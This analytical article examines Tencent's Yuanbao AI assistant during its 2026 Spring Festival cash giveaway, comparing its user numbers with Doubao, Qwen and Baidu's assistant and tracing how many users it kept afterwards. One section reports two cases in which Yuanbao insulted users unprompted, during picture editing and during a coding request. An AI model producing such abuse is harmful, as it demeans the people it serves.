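Users made 3.6 billion draws over sixteen days, an average of 225 million a day. With 50 million daily users, that is 4.5 draws each per day. The app presumably had fewer users in the first days, so the real average may have been higher. With 30 million users on a typical day, it would be 7.5 draws each. In either case, most people used far fewer than the 30 extra draws they could earn by sharing.

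If each AI task in the Create section, such as making a picture, earned one draw, those tasks produced at most 28% of all draws, and claims from shared packets produced at most another 6%. About two thirds must have come from other sources, such as chatting with the assistant or the extra draws for people who had reserved a place.

The rough average of 0.28 yuan per draw ignores the other packets. Tencent reported about 285 million claims and openings of shared packets, blessing packets and surprise packets in Yuanbao Pai. If 50 million people also collected the login packet on each of the sixteen days, that adds 800 million payments. Including these packets with the draws would lower the average to about 0.21 yuan, or three US cents. Both averages assume that Tencent gave away the whole pool. Larger prizes raise the average, so a typical draw probably paid less.

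### Learning to make New Year pictures

The tasks taught people to make images with AI without knowing how to describe them in words. In the Create section, a user could choose a holiday template and leave most of the image-making to the model. Tencent had also just added Hunyuan's image-to-image model, which alters a picture the user supplies. A grandfather could, for example, turn a family photo into a greeting card.

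People mostly used the app to wish each other money. According to Deep News, the most popular template in every age group was "Money Full Bag", followed by a horse-themed version of *fu*, the character for good fortune that families hang up at the New Year, and "This User is Getting Rich". Users under 20 preferred the "Inspiration" and "Fun Recreation" tools and sent each other memes as greetings. People between 30 and 40 favoured "New Year Moments", which made pictures for social media posts.

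Tencent released early figures on this activity on 6 February, Deep News reports. Use of image generation had risen thirtyfold since the giveaway page opened, new users were going through more than eight rounds of questions and answers a day, and the average user was spending over 80% more time in the app. In March, GMT8 Press' *Tencent's research and development investment reached a record high* (2026) also reported a thirtyfold increase, but in daily calls to the image model over the Spring Festival.

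These are large increases, but Tencent did not give the starting points. If people made few pictures before, thirty times as many may still be a modest number. An 80% increase in time could mean going from five minutes a day to nine, and people probably spent some of the extra minutes on the giveaway page itself.

The figure of eight rounds a day is more informative, because it describes what new users did instead of comparing them with an unknown earlier level. Asking for a greeting, then a shorter version, then a funnier one takes three rounds, so eight could be one conversation about a single New Year message or eight unrelated questions from someone who found the assistant useful. Chatting also earned draws, so the figure alone can't show whether users were curious about the assistant or trying to win prizes.

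The total of 1 billion creations is less impressive as a daily average. It works out to 62.5 million a day, or 1.25 for each of 50 million daily users. With 30 million daily users, the average would be just over two each. These averages are roughly what one would expect if many people made a picture to earn a draw and then stopped, though a smaller group may have made many for fun.

On 13 February, DoNews reported that Yuanbao had also added information from the travel company Tongcheng. Users who asked about a trip could get current answers and go straight to a booking page. People might find this more useful after the holiday than a picture of a bag of money, but Tencent's holiday totals do not show how many used it.

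### Yuanbao Pai

Tencent created Yuanbao Pai to give people a reason to stay in the app together. It began a trial with invited users on 26 January. At the time, Li expected the feature to open to everyone after the Spring Festival, but Tencent opened it on 1 February, along with the giveaway. The earlier launch makes sense because the holiday brought a large audience and many family members to invite.

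A user creates a group, called a *pai*, and invites others. The AI summarises chats and keeps members to their plans, and it can also act more like a member of the group. *30亿请客 vs 社交派对* (李, 2026) describes it joining conversations, picking up on jokes and making memes.

The groups can also listen to music or watch videos together. Tencent connected Pai to the full catalogue of QQ Music and to films and series that normally require a Tencent Video membership. With "Listen Together", members in different places can play the same song at the same time and talk about it in the group. Tencent later changed the feature so that the music keeps playing when a user switches to another group.

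Tencent then used live events to draw people into the groups. From 14 to 16 February, members could watch the NBA All-Star games in Pai and use the AI during the broadcast. Tencent also planned a shared live stream of Hunan Television's gala for the Lantern Festival, which ends the New Year season on the fifteenth day of the first lunar month.

Tencent does not appear to have announced how many people used Pai. It handed out surprise packets there more than 11 million times, so at most roughly 11 million people received one, or about a tenth of the monthly users. The actual number was probably smaller, because some people must have received several. Others may have used Pai without getting any. As with the main giveaway, a large share of Pai's participants, 47%, came from third-tier cities and smaller places.

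Most of these groups already existed on WeChat, which was a problem for Pai. To listen to music with six relatives, a user had to persuade all six to install Yuanbao and join a second family chat. A cash prize could help get them to install the app, but they could easily go back to chatting on WeChat afterward.

Sun (2026) makes a related objection in a TMTPost commentary from 2 February. Sun sees Yuanbao as a community product that depends on content, shared interests and atmosphere, and argues that red packets can give such a product only a short-term boost. WeChat's red packets suited a payment service because they moved money between people who knew each other. Red packets had no comparable connection with watching basketball or making memes.

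This objection applies more strongly to the cash than to Pai's features. The All-Star games gave strangers with a common interest something to discuss, which is how communities often start. In March, Lau said Tencent was exploring group chat because it believed the feature would increase use and retention. Tencent was also extending Pai beyond holiday use at home. That month, according to DoNews, it let users bring in OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and released a computer version with screen sharing and collaboration tools.

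### What did people choose to do?

Most of the activity that Tencent counted came with a possible reward. People made the 3.6 billion draws and opened the 64 million blessing packets to get money. Their reasons for making the billion creations were more mixed. Someone might have made one picture to earn a draw and two more because they enjoyed it, and Tencent's total includes all three.

Tencent could use its own records to better separate activity done for the money from real use. It could count the pictures people made after they had earned all the draws available for that task, or the questions they asked on days when they ignored the giveaway page. Neither measure would be perfect, because someone who came for the money might discover a real use for the assistant, which was much of the point of paying people to try it.

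People were more likely to watch and listen in Pai for their own enjoyment. A basketball fan could enjoy the All-Star games whether or not there was a packet to win. But the surprise packets may also have drawn people, and Tencent gave no viewing figures that might show how many came for the sport.

After the giveaway ended, Tencent planned to hand out more random packets on the fifth day of the New Year, 21 February, to people who chatted in Pai's themed groups. It also updated Yuanbao 159 times in 21 days, or between seven and eight times a day. If someone used the app more in late February than in January, the reason could have been a habit from the giveaway, another chance of money or improvements to the app.

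Lau's comments suggest that people still lacked a good reason to use Yuanbao. A month after the giveaway, he said Tencent was focused on finding "product market fit" for Yuanbao, meaning a product that does something enough people want, and on finding uses that belong in a chatbot app. He also saw chatbots as competing largely with search engines. The giveaway had taught millions of people to make festive pictures, but that is a poor substitute for answering the everyday questions people take to a search engine.

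### The crash and the insult

Heavy use caused a crash on 2 February, early in the giveaway. Tencent described it as brief instability in some services, which it later restored. Tencent released new packets at midnight, which made sudden surges in use more likely.

Chinese internet companies partly expect outages during holiday promotions. People familiar with earlier Spring Festival campaigns by the video app Kuaishou and the social network Xiaohongshu described them as extreme stress tests, 刺猬公社 reports. By that standard, Yuanbao's one short outage was fairly mild, but for people who had just installed the app, the crash was part of their first experience of it.

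A more embarrassing failure came on New Year's Eve, 16 February, when a man in Xi'an was using Yuanbao to make a greeting picture, as the giveaway had encouraged people to do. According to his account in Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026), the first pictures were normal but unsatisfactory, so he asked for changes. He sent about five instructions, none of which contained forbidden words or hints at abuse. In the last picture, Yuanbao replaced a wish for a happy New Year and a smooth career with a vulgar insult about his mother.

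The case drew wide attention on 25 February, nine days later. Yuanbao's official account apologised in a comment under a post about it and blamed abnormal output during a "multi-turn" conversation, in which the model uses the earlier messages as well as the latest one. Each correction therefore changes the input for its next answer. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports the same explanation and Tencent's statement that it had taken immediate steps to correct the problem.

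This explains when the failure occurred but not why the model produced an insult. One possibility is that a series of dissatisfied requests resembles the start of an argument, and the human writing used to train the model includes many arguments that turn abusive. That would fit an earlier case. *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) describes a user who asked Yuanbao to improve the code for a website and got the reply "Why are you so annoying?" Other replies told the user to get lost and to stop wasting people's time. Tencent also called that output abnormal, and said in early January that it had begun to investigate and improve the model.

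Two publicised cases are very few compared with a billion creations, and they are not enough to establish how often Yuanbao insulted people. But the second came about six weeks after Tencent had promised to deal with the first. It happened during an ordinary holiday task, when a user kept asking for a better picture, which is the kind of use Tencent hoped new users would learn.

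## How did Yuanbao fare against Doubao and Qwen over the holiday?

Baidu began handing out money on 26 January, six days before Yuanbao did. By 2 February, Alibaba had pledged 3 billion yuan (about US$430 million) to promote Qwen, three times the size of Tencent's giveaway. ByteDance had not announced any cash handouts by then, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Pledges 432 Million in Lunar New Year AI Subsidy War* (2026), but its cloud business had already become the AI partner for the state television gala.

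### What each company paid people to do

李 describes Tencent as betting on relationships, Alibaba on purchases and services, Baidu on information, and ByteDance on attention. Their offers fit that description fairly well. Most of the dates below come from Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), which relays a review by the bank Morgan Stanley.

| App | What users did for the reward | Main rewards | Dates |
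|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Logged in, used the AI and got friends to claim packets | Random cash, up to 10,000 yuan | 1–17 February |
| Doubao | Made greetings and pictures, and joined in during the gala | Cash up to 8,888 yuan, and 100,000 gadgets | 13–16 February |
| Qwen | Ordered goods through the AI and invited friends | 25-yuan vouchers, later also cash up to 2,888 yuan | 6 February to 3 March |
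| Baidu's assistant | Used its photo search and video tools | Cash | 26 January to 12 March |

Alibaba's offer was the easiest to understand. Anyone who updated the Qwen app or invited a new user got a 25-yuan voucher (US$3.60), enough for a cup of milk tea, and more than 300,000 drinks shops accepted it, according to Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). To spend the voucher, people generally had to ask the AI to place an order. A December column on TMTPost notes that most of the 3 billion yuan had to be spent this way.

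KrASIA's *Alibaba’s latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce* calls the campaign a more targeted commercial experiment than an ordinary chatbot giveaway. Agentic commerce is shopping in which an AI carries out the purchase. In mid-January, Alibaba had announced that Qwen could work with its shopping site Taobao and its travel service Fliggy. If customers kept ordering through Qwen after the holiday, Alibaba would gain sales as well as users. Tencent had no comparable way to earn money from someone who made a New Year picture in Yuanbao.

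Alibaba also paid users to recruit friends. Chen (2026), in *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages*, reports that inviters and their friends both received rewards, and that anyone who brought in three friends in a day entered a draw for up to 10,000 yuan. Alibaba's campaign therefore differed from Yuanbao's in emphasis, and WeChat blocked both companies' links.

Most people got more from Qwen. One voucher was worth about 90 average draws on Yuanbao's giveaway page, and it didn't depend on luck. Diandian's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026), a review by an app-data firm, also suggests that a cup of tea appealed more than posting codes in chats and annoying one's friends. (The "tofu buns" in the translated title are Doubao, whose name means a bun filled with bean paste.)

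Doubao's cash prizes were closer to Yuanbao's. Most users reported winning between 0.1 and 8.88 yuan, often 1.66 or 1.88, according to Deep News' *Doubao Enters AI Red Packet Competition with Top Prizes Reaching 8888 Yuan*. ByteDance also gave away robots, drones and other devices, which probably accounted for much more of its budget than the cash. Morgan Stanley valued the 100,000 devices at about 1.5 billion yuan, or about 15,000 yuan each.

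Tencent ran the cheapest of the three main campaigns, by a wider margin than the announced budgets suggest. Morgan Stanley multiplied Qwen's roughly 200 million holiday orders by 25 yuan and concluded that Alibaba had probably spent over 5 billion yuan. That estimate may be too high, because it assumes that every order used a full voucher. Diandian cites another research firm, DataEye, which put Qwen's campaign at 6 billion yuan, Doubao's at 1.5 to 2 billion and Yuanbao's at 1 billion.

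Baidu, by contrast, had built its assistant into a search app with more than 700 million monthly users, so people could take part without installing anything. Over a million did so on the first day, according to a January report from Huanqiu, a Chinese news site. Baidu's separate AI app barely benefited. Its daily audience peaked at 826,000, according to Wallstreetcn. That figure excludes people who joined through the main Baidu app, but that app's audience also shrank from week to week.

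### Five days at the top

Yuanbao reached first place on Apple's chart of free apps in China on 1 February and stayed there for five days. Diandian credits advertising in WeChat's Moments for the immediate jump. 刺猬公社 reports that Doubao had led the chart for months but was down to fifth by 4 February. The apps between them were Ant Afu, a health assistant from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, and two ByteDance apps, Douyin Jingxuan for videos and Qishui for music.

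Qwen took first place from Yuanbao on 6 February, the day its vouchers became available. Alibaba told the business news service Yicai that it had given away over a million milk-tea vouchers in less than three hours. Users placed 5 million orders within five hours and 10 million within nine. Wu Jia, Qwen's president, said first-day orders were 15 times what Alibaba had expected.

Alibaba, like Tencent four days earlier, was not ready for so many people. Users in several parts of China could not open the giveaway page, and the company said it was "urgently adding resources". Shops had trouble too, since someone had to make and deliver a drink for each successful order. Caixin shows delivery drivers lined up outside a milk-tea shop in Zhengzhou that day.

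Qwen then led Apple's chart until 13 February. By the 12th, its users had placed more than 120 million orders and said "Qwen, help me" 4.1 billion times, according to company figures in 崔 (2026), *AI购物时代开启!千问6天AI订单量破1.2亿单*. Nearly half of the orders came from counties and rural areas. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen App’s CNY Campaign Attracts Over 120 Million Orders* adds that about 1.56 million people aged 60 and over made their first online purchase through the app.

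Drinks made up a large part of this trade. The roughly 200 million orders placed by 23 February included 102 million cups of milk tea, fruit tea and coffee, Wallstreetcn reports. One order can contain several cups, so drinks may have made up less than half of all orders. People also booked many more flights, hotels and attraction tickets through Qwen than in the month before, although Alibaba did not give the earlier month's numbers.

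According to Diandian's App Store data, Yuanbao's downloads kept falling after Qwen's launch and fell further once Doubao's campaign was under way. But its weekly audience grew throughout the giveaway and reached 56 million in the week of 16 to 22 February, according to Wallstreetcn. The audience could grow while downloads fell because people who had already installed Yuanbao could return for their daily packet without downloading it again.

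### What a chart position measures

Apple's free chart mainly reflects recent downloads, though Apple doesn't publish the exact formula. Someone who opens an app every day for a year helps its rank only when they first install it. Popular apps can rank below much smaller ones because many of the people who want them already have them.

Doubao's ranking in February shows how misleading this can be. It ranked fifth on 4 February, but about 84 million people used it on the 10th, roughly twice as many as used Yuanbao on its best day, by the same firm's estimate. On 17 February, the morning after its busiest day, Doubao was still only third. Ant Afu was first, Yuanbao second and Qwen fourth, according to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026).

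Ant Afu did this with only 4.44 million App Store downloads over the whole holiday period, according to Diandian. Ant gave new users 16.8 yuan, and a gala sketch called "Blood Pressure Monitor" helped promote the app.

Li Hao, a delivery driver whom Ruwitch (2026) interviewed for NPR, got a free milk tea from Qwen and then went back to using Doubao. If Li had to install Qwen for the tea, that download helped Qwen's rank, but continued use of Doubao did not help Doubao's.

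Apple's chart also leaves out Android phones. In Diandian's figures, which include them, Doubao leads in both downloads and activity. Yuanbao's five days in first place are good evidence that Tencent persuaded people to install the app, but they don't show how many people used it or whether it was catching up with Doubao.

### The regulator calls a meeting

On 13 February, Doubao began giving out cash and Qwen started its second round of rewards. That day, China's State Administration for Market Regulation called in seven internet platforms: Alibaba, Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, JD, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale. It told them to obey the laws on competition, prices, consumer rights and online trade, and to avoid aggressive promotions and cutthroat competition (Cheng Yu, *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition*, 2026). Caixin's *Beijing Pressures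 Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026) adds that officials introduced compliance rules aimed at exclusivity deals and below-cost pricing.

The timing suggests that the meeting was a response to the AI giveaways, especially since all four companies running them had a platform on the list. But Cheng Yu's report, based on the regulator's statement, mentions neither AI nor red packets. CMS's *China regulatory update* says the meeting "may have been related" to the giveaways, though one of its headings presents the connection as fact.

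Regulators may have been concerned about competition in fast delivery, the AI promotions or both. JD, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, which were also on the list, compete to deliver meals and shopping quickly, and Chinese platforms had fought a costly subsidy war over takeaways in 2025. Qwen's vouchers were both an AI promotion and part of the delivery competition, because customers could spend them on Taobao Flash Sale.

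The meeting did not stop the holiday campaigns. On 16 February, Table.Media's *Subsidy battle* (2026) described Beijing as letting the companies carry on for the time being, despite months of official opposition to price wars. Alibaba later extended its vouchers from 23 February to 28 February, and then to 3 March. The regulator may have made companies more careful in their advertising, but there is no good evidence that it affected the contest between Yuanbao and its rivals.

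### Doubao's night on television

The Spring Festival Gala took place on 16 February, Lunar New Year's Eve. In late December, China's state broadcaster had announced that Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud arm, would be its exclusive AI cloud partner (Zhang and Xing, 2025, *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner*). Few viewers would have needed a cloud service, so ByteDance used the partnership to promote Doubao.

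Cheng Zi's *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza* describes how the hosts repeatedly encouraged people during the show to open Doubao and make a New Year greeting or a festive profile picture. ByteDance's models also produced some of what viewers saw on stage. About a month before the show, the directors had asked ByteDance's engineers to animate an ink painting of horses in the style of Xu Beihong. The engineers used Seedance 2.0, a video model they were still training, and sometimes made more than a hundred versions in a week.

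ByteDance reported 1.9 billion interactions with Doubao, over 100 million greetings and more than 50 million pictures. In the busiest minute, its models processed 63.3 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. It is unclear what period the 1.9 billion covers. Barbara Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* attributes it to the broadcast alone, while Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026) attributes it to all of New Year's Eve.

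Doubao's 1.9 billion interactions that day average about 13 for each of its 144.5 million users. The greetings and pictures make up only about 8% of the total, if each counted as one interaction. The rest may have been chat messages, attempts to win prizes or something else, so the total measures useful work no better than Yuanbao's 3.6 billion draws do.

The number is also smaller than the 11 billion phone shakes of WeChat's 2015 promotion, but AI requests need far more computing power. According to estimates a Volcano Engine executive gave 36Kr, an AI picture takes at least 100,000 times the computing power of a red-packet request. Handling 50 million pictures in one evening was therefore a serious technical test. Making pictures also gave viewers a chance to use Doubao for something, whereas in 2015 they only had to shake their phones.

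Doubao benefited from new AI models as well as from television. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 on 12 February and a new version of Doubao's language model on 14 February. Diandian credits Seedance with much of Doubao's continued growth after the gala, when the app returned to first place on Apple's chart. Because the launches and the gala came within a few days of each other, it is hard to tell how many people the gala brought and how many came to make videos.

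### Daily users, before and at the peak

QuestMobile's estimates allow a comparison of all three apps from one source. Wallstreetcn provides most of them through Morgan Stanley's review, and the TMTPost column gives Qwen's starting point and peak more precisely:

| App | Daily users before | Daily users at the peak | Increase | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 84 million (10 February) | 144.5 million (16 February) | 60.5 million | 1.7 |
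| Qwen | 7.07 million (before its launch) | 73.52 million (7 February) | 66.5 million | 10.4 |
| Yuanbao | 7 million (January) | 40.5 million (16 February) | 33.5 million | 5.8 |

Yuanbao grew nearly sixfold but still came third. Even on its best day, it had less than half as many users as Doubao had on an ordinary day before the gala. Doubao was about 12 times Yuanbao's size in January and between three and four times its size at the peak, but the gap between them widened from 77 million to 104 million users. Qwen started level with Yuanbao and gained twice as many users.

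Wallstreetcn gives Qwen a higher starting point, about 17 million daily users. This is probably a mistake, because it gives the same number for Qwen's average *weekly* audience before the campaign. Both could be true only if almost everyone who used Qwen in a week opened it every day. The TMTPost column's figure of 7.07 million is much more plausible.

Monthly user totals can't settle the comparison. A pre-holiday Asia Society briefing put Qwen at more than 100 million monthly users, which is hard to reconcile with 17 million weekly users unless the monthly figure includes people who used Qwen outside the app. The briefing put Doubao at 163 million monthly users, fewer than QuestMobile counted in an average week early in the year.

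Other companies that track apps disagree about second place. Reuters reported on 25 February that, according to AICPB, a website that tracks Chinese chatbots, Yuanbao rose from 20 million daily users in early February to 50 million on the 16th, while Qwen rose from under 10 million to 30 million. MoonFox, another Chinese data firm, also ranked Yuanbao ahead of Qwen, according to Nikkei Asia. AICPB's peak for Yuanbao is consistent with Tencent's claim of more than 50 million, and its higher starting figure may include the first days of the giveaway.

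Its figures for the other two apps are harder to believe. Pan and Goh report that Doubao passed 100 million on 16 February, about four times its level at the start of the month, which implies around 25 million a day in early February. Even if different people opened the app each day, its weekly audience would be only 175 million. QuestMobile put Doubao's average weekly audience at 179 million, so AICPB and QuestMobile cannot both be right.

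Alibaba's own figures also fit QuestMobile's data better than AICPB's. Alibaba said that more than 130 million people had made their first AI-assisted purchase through Qwen by 17 February. If no more than 30 million people used the app on any day, almost every buyer would have had to use it on only two or three of the twelve days. QuestMobile's weekly audiences of 134 million and 165 million before the gala are consistent with that many buyers. However, Alibaba had an interest in reporting a large number, and according to Ruwitch it had not published its daily user count.

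AICPB, MoonFox and QuestMobile all ranked Doubao first. Qwen was probably ahead of Yuanbao at its peak, although this is less certain than Doubao's lead.

### When Doubao passed 100 million

TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025) reported on 25 December, before the gala, that Doubao had reached 100 million daily users, citing people familiar with ByteDance's internal data. Pan and Goh's report can give the impression that Doubao first reached that mark at the gala, and Diandian also gives Lunar New Year's Eve as the date.

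December is the better date for when Doubao first reached 100 million daily users, because ByteDance can count its own users directly, while outside firms have to estimate them. The figure also fits QuestMobile's 155 million weekly users for mid-December, since the average user would have opened Doubao on four or five days of the week. QuestMobile's daily figure for 10 February is lower, at 84 million, but it may leave out some users whom ByteDance counts, such as those on computers, and Doubao may have had quieter days after first reaching 100 million. ByteDance did not publicly confirm the December figure, so some doubt remains.

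Doubao was already a habit for tens of millions of people when the holiday campaigns started. ByteDance used the gala to enlarge that audience, while Tencent was still trying to build one for Yuanbao. TechNode's sources said that ByteDance had spent less on marketing Doubao than on any of its other products with 100 million daily users, and that Doubao had grown partly through traffic from Douyin and the news app Toutiao.

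### How long people stayed in the apps

The influx of users lowered the average time people spent in all three apps. Doubao's users averaged 8.7 minutes a day in the week of the gala, down from 10.2 earlier in the year, according to the QuestMobile data in Wallstreetcn. Yuanbao's users averaged about 6.5 minutes a day over three weeks, 32% less than in January. Qwen's users averaged seven minutes a day in the week its vouchers arrived, five the next week and three the week after.

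By this measure Yuanbao did better than Qwen, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Someone who asks Qwen for a milk tea may get it in a minute, while someone collecting draws on Yuanbao has a reason to stay for several tasks. Qwen's short visits might therefore reflect convenience as well as weak interest.

QuestMobile's figure for Yuanbao contradicts Tencent's announcement on 6 February that time per user had risen by more than 80%. Tencent and QuestMobile may have used different starting periods or counted time differently. QuestMobile's estimate is more useful because it gives actual minutes, and because an influx of people collecting small prizes would tend to lower the average. Yuanbao nevertheless gained so many users that their combined time rose roughly fourfold between January and its peak. Doubao's total that day was still more than four times Yuanbao's.

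QuestMobile estimated that 58.5 million people used Qwen on 6 February, but only 14.8 million of them took part in its giveaway. The app had gained over 50 million users almost overnight, so many of those who didn't take part had presumably come for a voucher and could not open the overloaded page, though some may have been curious about an app that was suddenly in the news.

### The last week of February

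All three apps lost daily users after their peaks, and Yuanbao fell fastest, according to Pan and Goh, who used AICPB's data, and Morgan Stanley, which used QuestMobile's. In QuestMobile's data, Yuanbao quickly dropped back close to its level before the holiday. Doubao also declined but kept a larger audience than before. Qwen held up best, with AICPB still counting 22 million daily users on 21 February, down from its estimated peak of 30 million.

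However, Alibaba was still subsidizing Qwen's users at that point. Tencent's main giveaway had ended on 17 February, while Qwen's vouchers remained valid into March. Morgan Stanley warned that the voucher extensions were supporting Qwen's numbers, so Qwen's lead over Yuanbao at the end of the month was partly due to the continuing subsidies.

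## Did the new users stay after the holiday?

Most of the new users did not stay. In September 2026, seven months after the giveaway, Yuanbao had 37.33 million monthly users, down 25.1% from a quarter earlier, according to 网易. It ranked fourth among China's AI assistants, behind Doubao (419 million), Qwen (158 million) and DeepSeek (123 million). A year earlier, it had ranked third with about 33 million.

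### Who counted the 37 million

网易 credits these numbers only to third-party monitoring, but they almost certainly come from QuestMobile. DoNews published QuestMobile's third-quarter report on AI apps on 20 October, in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026), and its September totals for Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek match 网易's exactly. The report's text has no total for Yuanbao, so the 37.33 million probably comes from a chart or from QuestMobile's database.

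A quarterly fall of 25.1% means Yuanbao had just under 50 million monthly users in June by the same count. QuestMobile put Doubao at 345 million in March, Qwen at 166 million and DeepSeek at 127 million, according to 新浪网's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026). Yuanbao was outside the top three, which shows only that it had fewer than 127 million.

Xsignal, the data provider that adds app and web users together, supplies some of the missing figures. 杜 and 罗 report its June figure for Yuanbao, and the Beijing News's *AI应用月报* (2026) gives its August figure.

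| Month | Who counted | Yuanbao's monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Not identified | about 33 million |
| February 2026 | Tencent | 114 million |
| February 2026 | Xsignal | about 130 million |
| June 2026 | Xsignal | 79 million |
| June 2026 | QuestMobile | about 50 million |
| August 2026 | Xsignal | 67.9 million |
| September 2026 | QuestMobile | 37.33 million |

Xsignal's February figure and QuestMobile's June figure are calculations from the percentage declines, so they are approximate.

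Xsignal's totals are much higher than QuestMobile's, only partly because they include web users. Even for apps alone, Xsignal's half-year report gave Doubao 468 million monthly users in June, while QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of the year gave it 382 million. Most of the apparent drop from Xsignal's 67.9 million for August to QuestMobile's 37.33 million for September therefore comes from switching from one firm's figures to the other's.

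The two firms agree much more closely on how fast Yuanbao lost users. It lost about 7% of its users a month between June and August according to Xsignal, and about 9% a month between June and September according to QuestMobile.

### Why the 114 million is hard to compare

杜 and 罗 note that Tencent counted its February users by its own definition and never specified which days or devices the total covered. QuestMobile's estimates for Yuanbao were about a fifth lower than Tencent's, judging by the two companies' peak daily figures.

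Yuanbao lost well over half of its February audience. The drop from Tencent's monthly figure of 114 million to 37.33 million is 67%. If QuestMobile's monthly figure for February were lower than Tencent's by the same proportion as its daily figure, it would be about 92 million, and the loss would be about 60%.

The comparison with the previous year is somewhat more reliable, though it is not known who compiled the 33 million figure. Parameter, a finance site, gives a similar figure of 32 million for September 2025. By these figures, Yuanbao grew 13% to 17% in a year.

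Yuanbao grew more slowly than the market for standalone AI apps. QuestMobile's total for these apps rose 82.1% over the same year, to 546 million monthly users. Roughly one in nine of these people used Yuanbao in September 2025, and about one in fifteen a year later. People were also using search apps less, which should have helped a chatbot that Tencent saw as competing with search engines.

### A bad summer for almost everyone

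Some of the decline after June may have had little to do with Yuanbao. In July, 13 of the 20 largest AI apps lost monthly users, according to 杜 and 罗's report on that month. School and university holidays could be one reason, since students use these apps for their studies.

The two counters give quite different pictures of how Yuanbao did compared with its rivals:

| App | Xsignal, June to August | QuestMobile, mid-year to September |
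|---|---|---|
| Doubao | +5% | +10% |
| Qwen | −16% | −5% |
| DeepSeek | −14% | −5% |
| Yuanbao | −14% | −25% |

For the first three apps, the QuestMobile column compares September with the half-year ranking published by 三言财经, which may not describe June exactly. Yuanbao's figure is the quarterly change reported by 网易.

Xsignal's count shows Yuanbao doing no worse than Qwen or DeepSeek over the summer, while QuestMobile's shows it doing far worse. This could be partly because QuestMobile's period ends a month later, after classes had started again. If students went back to Qwen and DeepSeek in September but not to Yuanbao, the two counts could both be right. This is only a guess, because the counting methods also differ.

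### How many of the newcomers stayed

These totals don't measure retention, the share of new users who still use a product after a given time. Measuring retention requires following the same people. Tencent could do this from its records but does not appear to have published the result.

The totals set rough limits on how many new users stayed, assuming that Yuanbao had 33 million monthly users before the giveaway and that the other 81 million in Tencent's February total were new. If all the earlier users were still using Yuanbao in September, only about 4 million of the new users (5%) could have remained. If half of the earlier users had left, about 21 million new users (26%) could have remained.

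The second case is better for the giveaway but not for Yuanbao, because the app would also have lost half of the people who came without being paid. Both percentages may be too high, since some of September's users must have joined after February. They also combine figures from different sources, so they show how wide the range is and should not be taken as estimates.

Daily figures would be more useful, but Yuanbao's published ones seem to stop in late February, when its daily audience was already close to its pre-holiday level. The monthly total took longer to fall, as one would expect if many people kept the app and opened it occasionally.

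### The people who still used it

QuestMobile also measured how much each person used the apps in September. DoNews reports the figures for the first three, and National Business Daily adds those for Qwen and Kimi, an assistant from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

| App | Uses per person in the month | Minutes per person in the month |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 72.0 | 132.5 |
| DeepSeek | 64.9 | 136.7 |
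| Yuanbao | 38.7 | 78.6 |
| Kimi | 26.2 | — |
| Qwen | under 20 | — |

(National Business Daily has 65.9 uses for DeepSeek, so one of the two reports probably contains a typing error.)

Yuanbao's users opened the app a little more than once a day on average, about half as often as Doubao's users opened theirs. Visits were similar in length, at about two minutes for Yuanbao, 1.8 for Doubao and 2.1 for DeepSeek. Once people had a question for Yuanbao, they seem to have used it much as others used its rivals, but they had fewer occasions to open it or took some of their questions to another app.

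Doubao had about 11 times as many monthly users as Yuanbao, and their total time in the app (users multiplied by minutes) was about 19 times as long.

Yuanbao's remaining users were still more attached to it than Qwen's users were to Qwen. The decline itself may partly explain this, because people who rarely open an app are usually the first to leave, which raises the average attachment of those who remain.

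### What happened to Qwen's users

Qwen's vouchers also brought in many people who did not stay. QuestMobile's estimate of its daily users soon fell from a peak of 73.5 million to about 40 million, according to the TMTPost column. By 30 September the estimate was 29 million, about 60% below the peak but still four times the number before the vouchers.

Xsignal's monthly figures start higher, partly because they include web users. Qwen rose from 72 million users in January to 322 million in February, then settled between 170 and 190 million before climbing back above 200 million in June. In August it had about 175 million, 54% of its February total. Yuanbao had 67.9 million in August, about 52% of its February total.

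By this measure, people who came for milk tea were not noticeably more loyal than people who came for cash. Qwen was much better off in September mainly because it had attracted far more people in February, though its longer subsidies and its shopping and travel services may have helped too. The average user still opened it fewer than 20 times in September, which may be enough for an assistant that people use mainly for shopping.

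Doubao's monthly users, by contrast, rose from 345 million in March to 419 million in September, according to QuestMobile. Doubao had 181 million daily users on September 30, more than on the night of the gala.

### What Tencent told investors

On Tencent's results call of 18 March, management said it expected Yuanbao to "step up materially" once the app ran on Hunyuan 3.0, the next version of Tencent's model, according to the summary transcript in Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans): Sees clear opportunity to ramp up AI investment* (2026). The company also planned to more than double its spending on new AI products that year.

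One questioner asked why Tencent should do better than other companies that entered AI late. Management replied that catching up would be hard if AI were a single race, but it was many races, and new ones kept opening. Chatbots had once seemed to be the only gateway to AI, they said, but now there were also agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Tencent had just introduced several, including WorkBuddy. The answer defended Tencent's prospects in general, but it also implied that they depended less on Yuanbao.

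Dolphin Research had already drawn that conclusion in *TCEHY* (2026), a note published the same day. It describes Yuanbao's longer-term role as "more of a testbed" whose successful features would eventually move into WeChat and QQ.

Tencent lost patience with Yuanbao but kept investing heavily in AI. 杜 and 罗 report that its capital spending in the second quarter was 52.8 billion yuan, up 176% from a year earlier, and that Tencent said the increase was mainly for AI infrastructure. The money paid for computing capacity across the company.

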